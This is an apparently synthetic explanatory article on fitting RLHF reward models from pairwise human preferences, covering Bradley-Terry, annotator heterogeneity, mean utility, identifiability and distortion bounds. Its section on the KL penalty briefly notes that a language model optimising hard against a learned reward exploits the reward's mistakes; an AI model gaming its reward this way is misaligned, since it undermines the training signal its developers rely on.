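# Estimating reward functions from pairwise human preferences: Bradley-Terry and its alternatives

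## Reward models, pairwise choices and mean utility

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for the response. Developers of AI language models train it on the choices of human annotators, who pick the response they prefer from two responses to the same prompt. The reward model then replaces the annotators while the language model trains, because training needs far more judgements than people could supply. This whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

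Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, though alternatives exist. It converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that an annotator prefers one to the other. The model is simple and easy to fit, but it assumes that all annotators share the same preferences. When they don't, the fitted scores can converge to something other than the population's mean utility, and collecting more data will not correct the error.

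### The pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model towards higher scores.

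OpenAI's InstructGPT models are the usual reference case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors who wrote demonstrations for the first step of training and ranked responses for the second. The reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so nine responses give 36. Counting those pairs as 36 separate judgements overstates how much information they hold. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, so OpenAI had to keep all the pairs from each prompt together in training.

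In the third step the language model does not simply chase the highest score. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $r$ the reward model, $\pi$ the language model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly $\pi$ is penalised for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The InstructGPT team added the penalty because a language model that optimises too hard against a learned score exploits the score's mistakes.

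The exact solution of this problem multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\kappa}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If $\kappa$ is 0.1 and response A outscores response B by 1, the odds of A over B rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, roughly 22,000. Real training stops well short of the exact solution, but the order of two scores still matters a lot, because the third step amplifies the error if the reward model ranks the wrong response higher.

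### What a pairwise label records

A label holds very little: which of two responses one person picked on one occasion. It leaves out how strongly they felt.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled the approach up to deep neural networks before anyone applied it to chatbots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots or Atari games. They could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare them. The database recorded a preference as 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, and a tie as 0.5 for each clip. It excluded pairs that the contractor could not compare, so those pairs did not affect the fitted reward function.

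### The Bradley-Terry probability and its loss

The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B as

$$P(A \succ B) \;=\; \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} \;=\; \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Because the formula uses only differences, adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. The InstructGPT team could therefore shift their reward model so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average score of zero.

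To fit the scores, developers minimise the cross-entropy loss. For a pair in which the annotator chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_c) - r(y_r)\big)$$

and the Bradley-Terry estimator is the reward function that makes the average of this quantity over all labels as small as possible. Statisticians know the same procedure as maximum likelihood: it picks the scores under which the observed choices would have been most probable.

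If a pair has a score difference of 1 in favour of A, the loss is $-\ln 0.731$, or 0.31, when the annotator picks A and $-\ln 0.269$, or 1.31, when the annotator picks B. The slope of the loss determines the fit. Each label for A pushes the difference up with a weight of 0.269, and each label for B pushes it down with a weight of 0.731, so the two cancel when 73.1% of the labels favour A. If 100 people label this pair and 73 choose A, the best-fitting difference is $\ln(73/27)$, or 0.99. The fit reproduces the share of labels that favour A and uses no other information from the labels.

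In real datasets, most pairs get one label rather than 100, so the reward model has to pool information across similar pairs. The same principle still applies. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) formally describes each label as coming from an annotator drawn at random from a target population, and reward learning as the search for scores whose implied probabilities approximate the population's choice shares.

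*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who devised it in the late 1920s to rate chess players. At about the same time, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone developed a similar model for human judgements. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered Zermelo's formula in 1952. In 1959, R. Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about rational-looking choice, under which the chance of picking an option from a set is proportional to its worth. Christiano and colleagues drew on Luce's line of work to justify using the formula, and compared their reward scores to Elo ratings in chess.

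*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) observes that the original chess setting has players of fixed ability and games with random outcomes. When the analogy is applied to language models, the responses are the players and each annotator's verdict is the outcome of a game. The analogy fits well if verdicts vary because annotators are a little erratic, but less well if they vary because annotators want different things.

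### Noise and heterogeneity

The 73 labels out of 100 that favored A could come from 100 people with identical tastes, each of whom slightly prefers A and has a 73% chance of choosing it on a given day. They could also come from a population in which 73 people would always choose A and 27 would always choose B. With one label per person, the two populations produce the same data, so the Bradley-Terry estimator returns the same reward difference of 0.99 for both.

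Pairwise choices vary because of noise within each annotator and heterogeneity, meaning lasting differences between annotators. The random utility model is a standard way to represent both. Annotator $i$ attaches a stable utility $u_i(A)$ to response A, adds a new random disturbance each time they judge, and picks the response with the higher total. The disturbance represents the noise, and differences in $u_i$ across annotators represent the heterogeneity.

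The distribution of the disturbances determines the link function, the curve that turns a difference in score into a choice probability. Disturbances that follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with one long tail, give exactly the logistic link of the Bradley-Terry model. Normally distributed disturbances give the probit link of Thurstone's model. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two links usually fit data almost identically, so the choice between them rarely matters much.

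RLHF practitioners have mostly focused on noise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) presents the Bradley-Terry model as a description of a single "noisy or unreliable oracle". Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, reasoning that people slip up at some constant rate even when the right answer is obvious. With that adjustment, a score difference of 1 predicts a 71% choice share instead of 73%, and the predicted share never exceeds 95%, however large the difference. This is a sensible correction for carelessness, but it applies equally to everyone, so it does not account for heterogeneity.

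The agreement rates that developers usually publish don't show how much of the disagreement in real data is noise, because they compare different people. The InstructGPT contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, the 72.6% rate could come from identical annotators who each pick the favoured response about 84% of the time. It could also come from a population in which about 84% of annotators always choose one response and the rest always choose the other. Asking the same person the same question twice would distinguish these cases, since people would repeat their own answer about 73% of the time in the first and every time in the second.

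When people's preferences differ, fitting one score to everyone's labels is no longer just measurement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it a social-choice assumption because the pooled score reflects a rule for combining those preferences, which depends on who supplied the labels and which loss the developer minimised.

### The linear reward model and mean utility

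A combined score can only be judged right or wrong against a target. In most of what follows, that target is mean utility, which is the utility each annotator assigns to a response, averaged over the population of annotators.

Mean utility is easiest to handle in a linear reward model. Developers typically build a reward model by taking a language model and adding what Lambert calls a small linear head. The language model converts the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, its final hidden state, and the head multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Write $\phi(x)$ for the list of numbers, the feature vector, where $x$ now stands for a prompt and response together. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, use the same form to describe people. Each annotator has a utility vector $\beta$, and their utility for $x$ is

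$$u(x;\beta) = \langle \phi(x), \beta \rangle$$

the sum of the features, each multiplied by that annotator's weight on it. Mean utility is then $\langle \phi(x), \bar\beta \rangle$, where $\bar\beta$ is the average of the annotators' vectors. The linear form costs no generality as long as the features can be anything at all. In practice developers usually train the features along with the head, whereas the theory mostly holds them fixed.

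Averaging utilities across annotators requires a common unit, which here is the spread of the noise in their choices. The model assumes this spread is the same for every annotator, so a utility difference of 3 gives each of them a 95% chance of picking the response with the higher utility.

The remaining definitions use a small example with two features, detail and warmth, and two annotators, Ana and Ben, weighted equally. Ana's utility vector is $(2, 1)$. Ben's is $(1, -3)$, so he likes detail and dislikes warmth. The mean utility vector is $(1.5, -1)$. Suppose one response has one more unit each of detail and warmth than another. Ana values it 3 higher and picks it 95% of the time. Ben values it 2 lower and picks it 12% of the time. Its mean utility is 0.5 higher.

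The pooled labels favour the first response 53.6% of the time, and the score difference that reproduces this share is 0.14, well short of 0.5. The gap arises because the average of two values on an S-shaped curve is not the curve's value at the average input.

In a second pair, the gap is two units of detail and two of warmth. A linear reward model that gave the first pair a difference of 0.14 must give this one 0.29, and so predict a share of 57%. The true share is 50.8%. No single weight vector can match both pairs, so the model is misspecified, meaning that it cannot reproduce the process that generated the data, whatever its parameters. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, give an example of a cause other than heterogeneity: preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, which no set of scores can represent. They also point out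 that $n$ items have $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise probabilities but only $n-1$ free scores to explain them. For ten responses, nine scores have to account for 45 probabilities.

A misspecified model can be useful whether or not it leads to the right target. An estimator is consistent if it converges to its target as the number of labels grows without limit. An estimator's total error consists of sampling error, which comes from having a finite number of labels and shrinks as they accumulate, and bias, which here means the gap that remains in the limit. If a developer fitted Ana and Ben's first pair on its own, 100 labels would give an estimate of 0.14 with a standard error of 0.20, and it would be hard to tell that anything was wrong. With 10,000 labels, the standard error would fall to 0.02, but the estimate would still be 0.14, while the target is 0.5.

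The sign is correct here, but the Bradley-Terry estimator can rank the wrong response first when preferences are heterogeneous. Other losses aim to prevent this.

### Four ways to score an estimate

Because a reward model's overall scale is interchangeable with the penalty weight $\kappa$, most comparisons ignore the length of the estimated vector and look only at its direction. The angular error is the angle between the estimate $\hat\beta$ and the true mean utility vector:

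$$\alpha = \arccos \frac{\langle \hat\beta, \bar\beta \rangle}{\|\hat\beta\|\,\|\bar\beta\|}$$

An angle of zero degrees means the estimate points in the same direction as the true mean utility, and 180 degrees means it points in the opposite direction. The disagreement rate is the share of pairs on which the estimate and the true mean utility pick different winners. Both measures require the true mean utility, which nobody has for a real population, so researchers can compute them only in simulations where they chose the annotators' utilities.

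With real data, developers fall back on measures that need only labels. Held-out pairwise accuracy is the share of labels, set aside during fitting, on which the annotator chose the response with the higher score. Even a perfect reward model would score below 100%. Under Bradley-Terry, it would score 73% if every pair had a true difference of 1 and all annotators had the same tastes. Because accuracy is measured against the choice of whoever labelled each pair, it also rewards siding with the majority. The majority's favourite can differ from the response with the higher mean utility when a minority feels strongly.

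Calibration asks whether the predicted probabilities match observed shares: among all the pairs where the reward model gives A a 73% chance, do annotators choose A about 73% of the time? The Bradley-Terry estimator aims at something close to this by construction. In the linear model, with $X$ for the difference between the two feature vectors and $Y$ equal to 1 when the annotator picks the first response, Aouad and colleagues show that it satisfies

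$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(X^\top \hat\beta)\,X\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[Y X\big]$$

so predicted and observed choices match on average once each pair is weighted by its feature differences. The condition does not guarantee a match within every band of predictions. Even a perfect match would tell us little about mean utility. Fitted alone, Ana and Ben's first pair gets a prediction of 53.6%, which is exactly right as a forecast, from a score difference less than a third of the one it should have.

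### Converting an angle into a disagreement rate

Angles are convenient for proofs, but a developer would rather know how many pairs come out wrong. Under one condition the conversion is simple.

The estimate picks the first response when $\langle X, \hat\beta \rangle$ is positive, and true mean utility picks it when $\langle X, \bar\beta \rangle$ is positive. Only the part of $X$ that lies in the plane containing $\hat\beta$ and $\bar\beta$ affects either sign, so the problem is two-dimensional however many features there are. In that plane, draw the line at right angles to each vector. Each line separates the pairs that its vector awards to the first response from those that it awards to the second. The two lines cross at the angle $\alpha$, and the verdicts differ in the two opposite wedges between them. If feature differences are equally likely to point in any direction, the wedges hold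 a share $2\alpha/360$ of the pairs:

$$\text{disagreement rate} = \frac{\alpha}{180^\circ}$$

An angular error of 90 degrees then means 50% disagreement, no better than a coin toss.

Real features do not behave this way. In an experiment with simulated annotators, Aouad and colleagues measured an angular error of about 63 degrees for the Bradley-Terry estimator and 41 degrees for their alternative. Under the formula, those errors would give disagreement rates of 35% and 23%, but the measured rates were 12 or 13% and about 8%.

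The likely cause is that some features vary more than others. The feature vectors had 2,880 entries from the last hidden layer of a language model, and such entries tend to vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. A two-dimensional example shows the effect. The true vector is $(1, 0)$, the estimate is $(1, 1)$, 45 degrees away, and the feature differences are normally distributed. If both features vary equally, the disagreement rate is 25%. If the first feature varies five times as much as the second, the rate drops to 6%, because the mistaken weight on the second feature seldom changes the winner. If the second varies five times as much as the first, the rate rises to 44%.

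If the differences are normally distributed with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the formula holds when the angle is measured between $\Sigma^{1/2}\hat\beta$ and $\Sigma^{1/2}\bar\beta$. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ stretches each direction by how much the pairs vary along it. The measured disagreement rates correspond to angles of roughly 22 and 14 degrees between these rescaled vectors.

The raw angle also depends on how the features are scaled. Multiplying one feature by ten and dividing everybody's weight on it by ten changes the angle but leaves every score and predicted choice the same. The disagreement rate doesn't change under this rescaling, but it depends on which pairs are counted. If the current responses barely vary in some direction, a mistaken weight there adds almost nothing to the disagreement rate. Reinforcement learning may still push the language model a long way in that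 direction, because the mistaken weight contributes to the reward like any other.

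## Choosing a target that pairwise choices can identify

Mean utility is one of several ways to combine the preferences of people who disagree, and a developer who chooses it still has to check that it's possible to determine it from the labels. Choice data identify a quantity if any two populations that would produce the same data, in unlimited amounts, also have the same value of that quantity. If two populations with different mean utilities would produce identical labels, no estimator can estimate both means correctly.

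### The candidate targets

The best argument for mean utility is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955, and Aouad and colleagues base their choice of target on it. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences over gambles follow the usual axioms of expected utility, that society's preferences follow them too and treat everybody alike, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. Under these assumptions, social welfare must be the sum of individual utilities, up to a choice of zero and unit. Mean utility also suits the last step of RLHF because a language model's expected reward is an average too. A model that maximises expected mean utility therefore maximises the average of people's expected utilities.

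The theorem leaves open how to put two people's utilities on one scale. Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between gambles, while a reward model's come from choices between definite responses, a difference that Aouad and colleagues acknowledge. The reward model's unit of utility is the spread of the noise in those choices, so an annotator who labels more carefully than another counts for more, even if she cares no more about the responses. Halving her noise doubles every utility difference measured for her, and so doubles her influence on the mean. There is no obvious reason why people who label more consistently should care more about the responses.

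Majority voting avoids this problem because it only counts how many people prefer each response in a pair, which requires no common unit. A response that beats every other by majority is a Condorcet winner. There may not be one, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A even when each person's own ranking is consistent. In that case, the voting rule known as maximal lotteries picks a response at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other lottery would beat it more than half the time. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) applies this rule to language models by training a model so that no other model's responses would beat its own in more than half of comparisons. Majority voting ignores how strongly people feel, so 51 people with a faint preference outvote 49 with a strong one.

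The Borda count of a response is the share of its comparisons that it wins, across all opponents. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A is the Condorcet winner, since 60% of people prefer it to each rival. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so its Borda count is 70%, compared with 60% for A. The example shows the method's appeal, since Borda favors B, which nobody ranks last, over A, which 40% of people rank last. It also shows the standard complaint that removing C, which is nobody's first choice, would make A the winner. Borda counts matter here because a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by them under suitable conditions.

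Any of these rules can leave a small group badly served, and some researchers would rather protect whichever group fares worst. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) minimises the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the utility it would get from a language model tuned to that group alone, minus the utility it gets from the shared model. Regret is a better target for pairwise data than raw utility. If one group valued every response 5 points more, its choices would stay the same, but a different group might now have the lowest utility. Regret would not change, because the extra 5 points cancel when one utility is subtracted from the other. A developer still has to work out which labels came from which group.

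Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim instead for proportionality, where a language model's outputs reflect each body of opinion according to its share of the population. An adjustable setting trades this off against choosing the Condorcet winner. Their method infers a set of population make-ups that could have produced the pairwise data, and the rest of this section explains why it may be impossible to identify a single make-up from binary labels.

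### When a slight preference outvotes a strong one

Take a blunt answer and a gentle answer to the same question. For 70% of people the blunt one is better by 1 unit of utility, and for the other 30% it is worse by 9. Its mean utility relative to the gentle answer is

$$0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 9 = -2.0$$

and the share of labels that favour it is

$$0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-9) = 0.7 \times 0.7311 + 0.3 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.512$$

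The blunt answer has a true mean utility of −2.0, but the Bradley-Terry estimator scores it at $\ln(0.512/0.488)$, or about +0.05. This is a case of a more general two-type example from Aouad and colleagues, in which the estimator gets the sign wrong when the loss $M$ is at least 3 and the group that gains makes up between 70% and $1 - 1/M$ of the population.

Larger losses hardly change the labels. If the minority lost 900 instead of 9, mean utility would fall to −269.3, but the blunt answer would still win 51% of the labels because the minority already rejects it almost every time.

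This mistake comes from a limit of the data, not from the cross-entropy loss. The sign estimator makes it too, because it picks the predicted winners that agree with the most labels, and most labels favour the blunt answer. A second population in which everybody gains 0.047 from the blunt answer would also produce a 51.2% share. With one anonymous label per person on this one pair, no method can distinguish the two populations, even though the blunt answer is right for the second and badly wrong for the first. The example therefore gives no reason to prefer either estimator.

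The response that most people prefer can still lose the majority of labels. If the 70% gained 0.5 instead of 1, they would still prefer the blunt answer, but it would win only 43.6% of labels, because people with a slight preference often pick the other response. Without further assumptions, the labels identify only the share of choices each response wins in each pair and anything a developer can compute from those shares, including the majority of labels, the Borda count over a fixed pool of comparisons, and the equilibrium in NLHF when it uses the same choice shares. They do not identify mean utility, the number of people on each side, or the welfare of the worst-off group.

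In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out exactly what choices on a single pair can't determine. To noise and heterogeneity, they add a third possible cause of a 50/50 split, which is annotators who have no preference and would rather skip the question, but whom the interface forces to choose. More anonymous labels won't separate these causes, although the sensible response to each is different.

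Asking the same annotator the same question twice separates noise from heterogeneity and measures the heterogeneity. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the rate at which two different people disagree, minus the rate at which one person contradicts themselves, equals half the variance between people in their average answer (scoring answers as +1 and −1). In the blunt-answer population, two people disagree 50% of the time and one person contradicts themselves 27.5% of the time. In the population where everyone gains 0.047, both rates are 50%. The calculation assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their tastes are fixed, so it overstates how much people's tastes differ if annotators remember their first answer and repeat it. The paper's experiments all use synthetic annotators, which have no such memory.

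Asking each person the same question repeatedly would reveal the split between the camps, but not the mean. Someone who loses 9 from the blunt answer picks it about once in 8,100 tries, and someone who loses 90 effectively never does. Distinguishing these two people on this pair would take thousands of repeats each.

### How much utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that, with more than two responses, even the full pattern of pairwise comparisons does not always identify the best one, and they calculate how much mean utility can be lost as a result. They scale every person's utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that a person prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(b\,(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $b$ sets how sharply choices respond to utility. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, with unlimited labels, of the highest mean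 utility any language model could achieve to the mean utility the method achieves, so a perfect method has a distortion of 1.

If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

when there are many responses. Gölz and colleagues suggest a way to choose $b$. Someone who picks their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time has a $b$ of about 4.6, and the bound is then 2.34.

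The proof uses a population much like the one with the blunt answer. For example, with $b = 4.6$, suppose one special response is worth 1 to 1% of people and 0 to everyone else, while every other response is worth about 0.0043 to the remaining 99% and 0 to the 1%. The minority chooses the special response over any other 99% of the time, and the majority chooses it slightly less than half the time. These effects cancel, so every pair of responses splits 50/50. The special response has a mean utility of 0.01 and the others 0.0043, a ratio of 2.34, but a developer who sees only the comparisons could find it only by guessing.

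Gölz and colleagues show that, even with two or more comparisons per person, the bound applies to any method that gives a Condorcet loser (a response that loses to every other) no more than an even share of the probability. Borda and maximal lotteries both satisfy that condition. The extra comparisons could in principle help a method that doesn't, because they could reveal the special response's supporters, who would keep choosing it. But such a method would sometimes have to favour a response that loses every vote.

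NLHF matches the lower bound, so no method has a better distortion guarantee. It can still choose badly in a particular case. With utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and $b = 9$, the blunt answer has a mean utility of 0.078 and the gentle one 0.3. NLHF picks the blunt answer, at a distortion of 3.9, which is within its guarantee of 4.5.

The bounds are worse for standard RLHF. If the language model may drift any distance from its starting point, distortion is at least about $b$ for large $b$ and at most the square of the formula above (the square is 5.5 at $b = 4.6$). Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. If the developer limits that drift, the worst case for both RLHF and DPO grows exponentially in $b$, while NLHF keeps its original guarantee.

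The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the pairs that annotators compare and the responses that the language model can produce. Suppose 96% of people value response A at 0.22, B at 0 and C at 1, while 4% value B at 1 and the others at 0. With $b = 4.6$, B beats C in 4.9% of comparisons and A beats C in 4.6%. If C appears in the data several hundred times as often as A or B, comparisons with C largely determine the fitted scores, and B scores higher than A even though A beats B 70% of the time. This would not matter if the language model could produce C. But if the starting model almost never produces C, and the limit on drift prevents it from learning to, training moves it to B, which has a mean utility of 0.04, compared with 0.21 for A.

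This result deserves less weight than its size suggests because it assumes that annotators compare responses drawn from a very different distribution than the starting model's. In the usual description of RLHF, the starting model generates the pairs. Gölz and colleagues leave open how high the distortion of RLHF can be when the two distributions match, apart from the lower bound of about $b$. They also prove that the distortion has no upper limit if the two responses in a pair are not independent draws. This is a concern for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models with a Bradley-Terry fit, because it deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

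### Choices between two and choices among three

A developer might want more than the mean. Serving groups separately, or protecting the worst-off one, takes the whole distribution of preferences. Chidambaram and colleagues show that one binary label per person cannot supply it, even with a linear reward model and infinitely many people. Let half the population have utility vector $\beta$ and the other half $-\beta$. For every pair, the share that favours the first response is

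$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(\langle x,\beta\rangle) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-\langle x,\beta\rangle) = \tfrac12$$

where $x$ is the difference between the two feature vectors. The value of $\beta$ drops out. Two camps with violently opposed tastes produce the same labels as two camps that barely disagree.

Asking people to pick the best of three responses can distinguish a population divided over detail from one that is indifferent to it. Suppose an extra unit of detail raises the reward by 2 for half of all annotators and lowers it by 2 for the other half. If they choose among one response with the extra unit and two without it, all otherwise equal, those who like detail pick the detailed response 79% of the time and those who dislike it pick it 6% of the time. The average is 42.5%, compared with 33.3% in an indifferent population. With only one response of each kind, the shares are 88% and 12%, which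 average to 50%, the same as in an indifferent population.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reach a similar conclusion without the logistic curve. They assume that people's utilities for a list of responses follow a joint normal distribution, so utilities for different responses can be correlated. For three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations fit the same pairwise shares, because each share depends only on the average difference in utility divided by the spread of that difference. Doubling both leaves the share unchanged. Best-of-three choices identify both the means and the correlations, once the researcher fixes an arbitrary zero and scale. Pairwise shares still identify the sign of the average difference, which suggests that knowing the shape of the population's utility distribution can make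 part of the target identifiable.

Developers don't have to ask for three-way choices everywhere. MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people's preferences* reports that a combination of best-of-three and best-of-two choices carries the same information. Some existing data may already contain this information. The InstructGPT contractors' rankings are richer than best-of-three choices, but OpenAI split them into pairs to fit the reward model. A sum of pairwise losses depends only on how often each response beat each of the others, so it discards the information that the rankings added.

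### How similar responses reveal the mean

These negative results seem to conflict with an older theorem. In *The random coefficients logit model is identified* (2012), Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari proved that choices can identify how preferences vary across a population when utilities are linear and the noise is the kind that gives the Bradley-Terry curve. Chidambaram and colleagues rely on this theorem for the claim about three-way choices, and Aouad and colleagues cite it for the claim that binary choices identify the mean utility vector.

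The argument for the mean is short. Write $P(x)$ for the share of people who choose the first response when the feature difference is $x$. The logistic curve has a slope of one quarter at zero, so for small differences

$$P(x) = \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[\sigma(\langle x,\beta\rangle)\big] \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac14\langle x,\bar\beta\rangle$$

The logistic curve is almost straight near zero, so when utility differences are small, averaging people's choice probabilities gives almost the same result as applying the curve to their average utility difference. The curve's slope at zero is 1/4, so the mean utility vector is four times the slope of the choice share at zero.

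This works even for the population on which both estimators failed earlier, if bluntness comes in degrees and utility is linear in it. The table shows the share of labels that favour the blunter answer as the gap in bluntness shrinks. The last column is the Bradley-Terry score for that pair alone, divided by the gap.

| Gap in bluntness | Share for the blunter answer | Implied utility of a full unit |
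|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.2% | +0.05 |
| 0.5 | 43.9% | −0.49 |
| 0.1 | 45.4% | −1.84 |
| 0.01 | 49.5% | −2.00 |

When two options differ by a full unit, the minority's choice probabilities are already at their limit, so they can't reflect a stronger objection. No one is near that limit if the difference is only a hundredth of a unit, so strong preferences count in proportion to their strength and the implied utility is the true mean.

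The same formula explains why pairwise choices don't reveal how much preferences vary. The logistic curve is symmetric about its midpoint, so replacing indifferent people with equal numbers at $\beta$ and $-\beta$ changes the spread of preferences but not the mean or the choice shares. With three options, the curve isn't symmetric about its value at indifference, one third, so the spread does affect the choice shares.

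Gölz and colleagues reach a negative result for the mean itself because they assume much less. Their responses form a finite list with no features, and a person can attach any utility to any item. Knowing how people choose between two responses therefore doesn't help predict how they would choose between two more similar ones. Fox had met the same obstacle in economics. In *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices*, Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011) drop observed product characteristics and find that choices only partly identify the distribution of preferences, even when researchers vary the set of options.

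| Result | Assumptions | Target | Identified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gölz and colleagues | Finite list, no features, one binary label per person | Response with the highest mean utility | No |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | Linear utilities, logistic noise, one binary label per person | Full distribution of preferences | No |
| Fox and colleagues, as Aouad and colleagues use it | Linear utilities, logistic noise, binary labels, feature differences that fill a region around zero | Mean utility vector | Yes |
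| Fox and colleagues, as Chidambaram and colleagues use it | Linear utilities, logistic noise, enough variety in three-way choices | Full distribution of preferences | Yes |

Econometricians also distinguish between identifying a mean and identifying a full distribution. *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models* (2020) shows that the moments of people's weights (their mean, variance and so on) are identified in a broad class of models, and extends this result to the full distribution only where the moments determine it. *Nonparametric classes for identification in random coefficients models* (2021) shows that a researcher has to assume more about the distribution of the weights when the features in the data cover a narrower range. Even when the distribution is identified, the result can be of little practical use. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016)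 proves that under the conditions of Fox and colleagues, identification of the distribution's quantiles is "irregular", which in practice means that estimates of them converge more slowly than ordinary averages do.

The mean has its own practical problems. Comparisons between similar responses can identify it, but each label carries little information. At a gap of 0.1 in the bluntness example, it takes about 480 labels to put the share two standard errors away from 50%, and at a gap of 0.01 it takes 40,000. The method also assumes that annotators choose between nearly identical answers exactly as the logistic curve predicts, but real annotators might click the left-hand button by default. Aouad and colleagues add that Fox and colleagues did not supply a practical estimator.

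A developer could instead collect more labels on each pair. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) considers a dataset in which every type of user labels every pair, and gives a consistent method for training the language model directly, using only the pairs on which all types agree. Agreement reveals the mean utility difference if choices follow the logistic curve. A person's odds of choosing the first response are then $e$ raised to the utility difference. Multiplying everyone's odds gives $e$ raised to the sum of the differences, which is also the odds that a unanimous verdict favours the first response. Ana and Ben, from the earlier example, value a response at +3 and −2 relative to its rival. They both choose it 11.4% of the time and both choose the rival 4.2% of the time. The log of the ratio of these rates is 1, and dividing by the number of people gives 0.5, their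 true mean utility difference.

The drawback is that the method discards every label on which the annotators disagree, which is 84% of them for Ana and Ben. Ten annotators split seven to three over the blunt answer would agree unanimously about once in 10,000 attempts. The paper's suggested remedy is to train a reward model for each type and average the scores, which again requires knowing who belongs to which type.

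Aouad and colleagues keep the cheap anonymous labels and instead assume that people's deviations from the mean utility are symmetric. Under this assumption, the majority of labels on every pair favours the response with the higher mean utility. Farias (2026), in *Preference Modeling for LLM Alignment under Heterogeneity*, calls the assumption relatively mild. The population in the blunt-answer example violates it, because 70% of people are 3 above the mean and 30% are 7 below. A developer who has only one anonymous label per person on that pair cannot detect the violation.

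## What the Bradley-Terry estimator recovers when annotators differ

Under the symmetry assumption, the labels are enough to determine the direction of mean utility. The Bradley-Terry estimator can still get that direction wrong, however many labels the developer collects, because the scores it converges to depend on how decisive each annotator is and on which pairs the developer chose to compare.

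### When the model fits

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out which datasets a Bradley-Terry model can reproduce. Write $P(A,B)$ for the share of all labels that record a win for A over B. A set of scores reproduces the choice shares exactly if, and only if, there is a positive function $h$ with

$$\frac{P(A,B)}{P(B,A)} = \frac{h(A)}{h(B)}$$

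for every pair in the data. The scores are then $r = \log h$. The left side is the odds that A beats B, so the condition means that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1.

Heterogeneity usually breaks this rule. Suppose half of all annotators assign A a reward 3 higher than B's and B a reward 3 higher than C's, while the other half are indifferent. A beats B and B beats C in 72.6% of labels each, or at odds of 2.65. For Bradley-Terry to fit, A would have to beat C at the product of those odds, 7.0, or 87.6% of the time. It actually wins 74.9%, because the annotators with a preference were already nearly certain in the first two comparisons and the others still choose at random.

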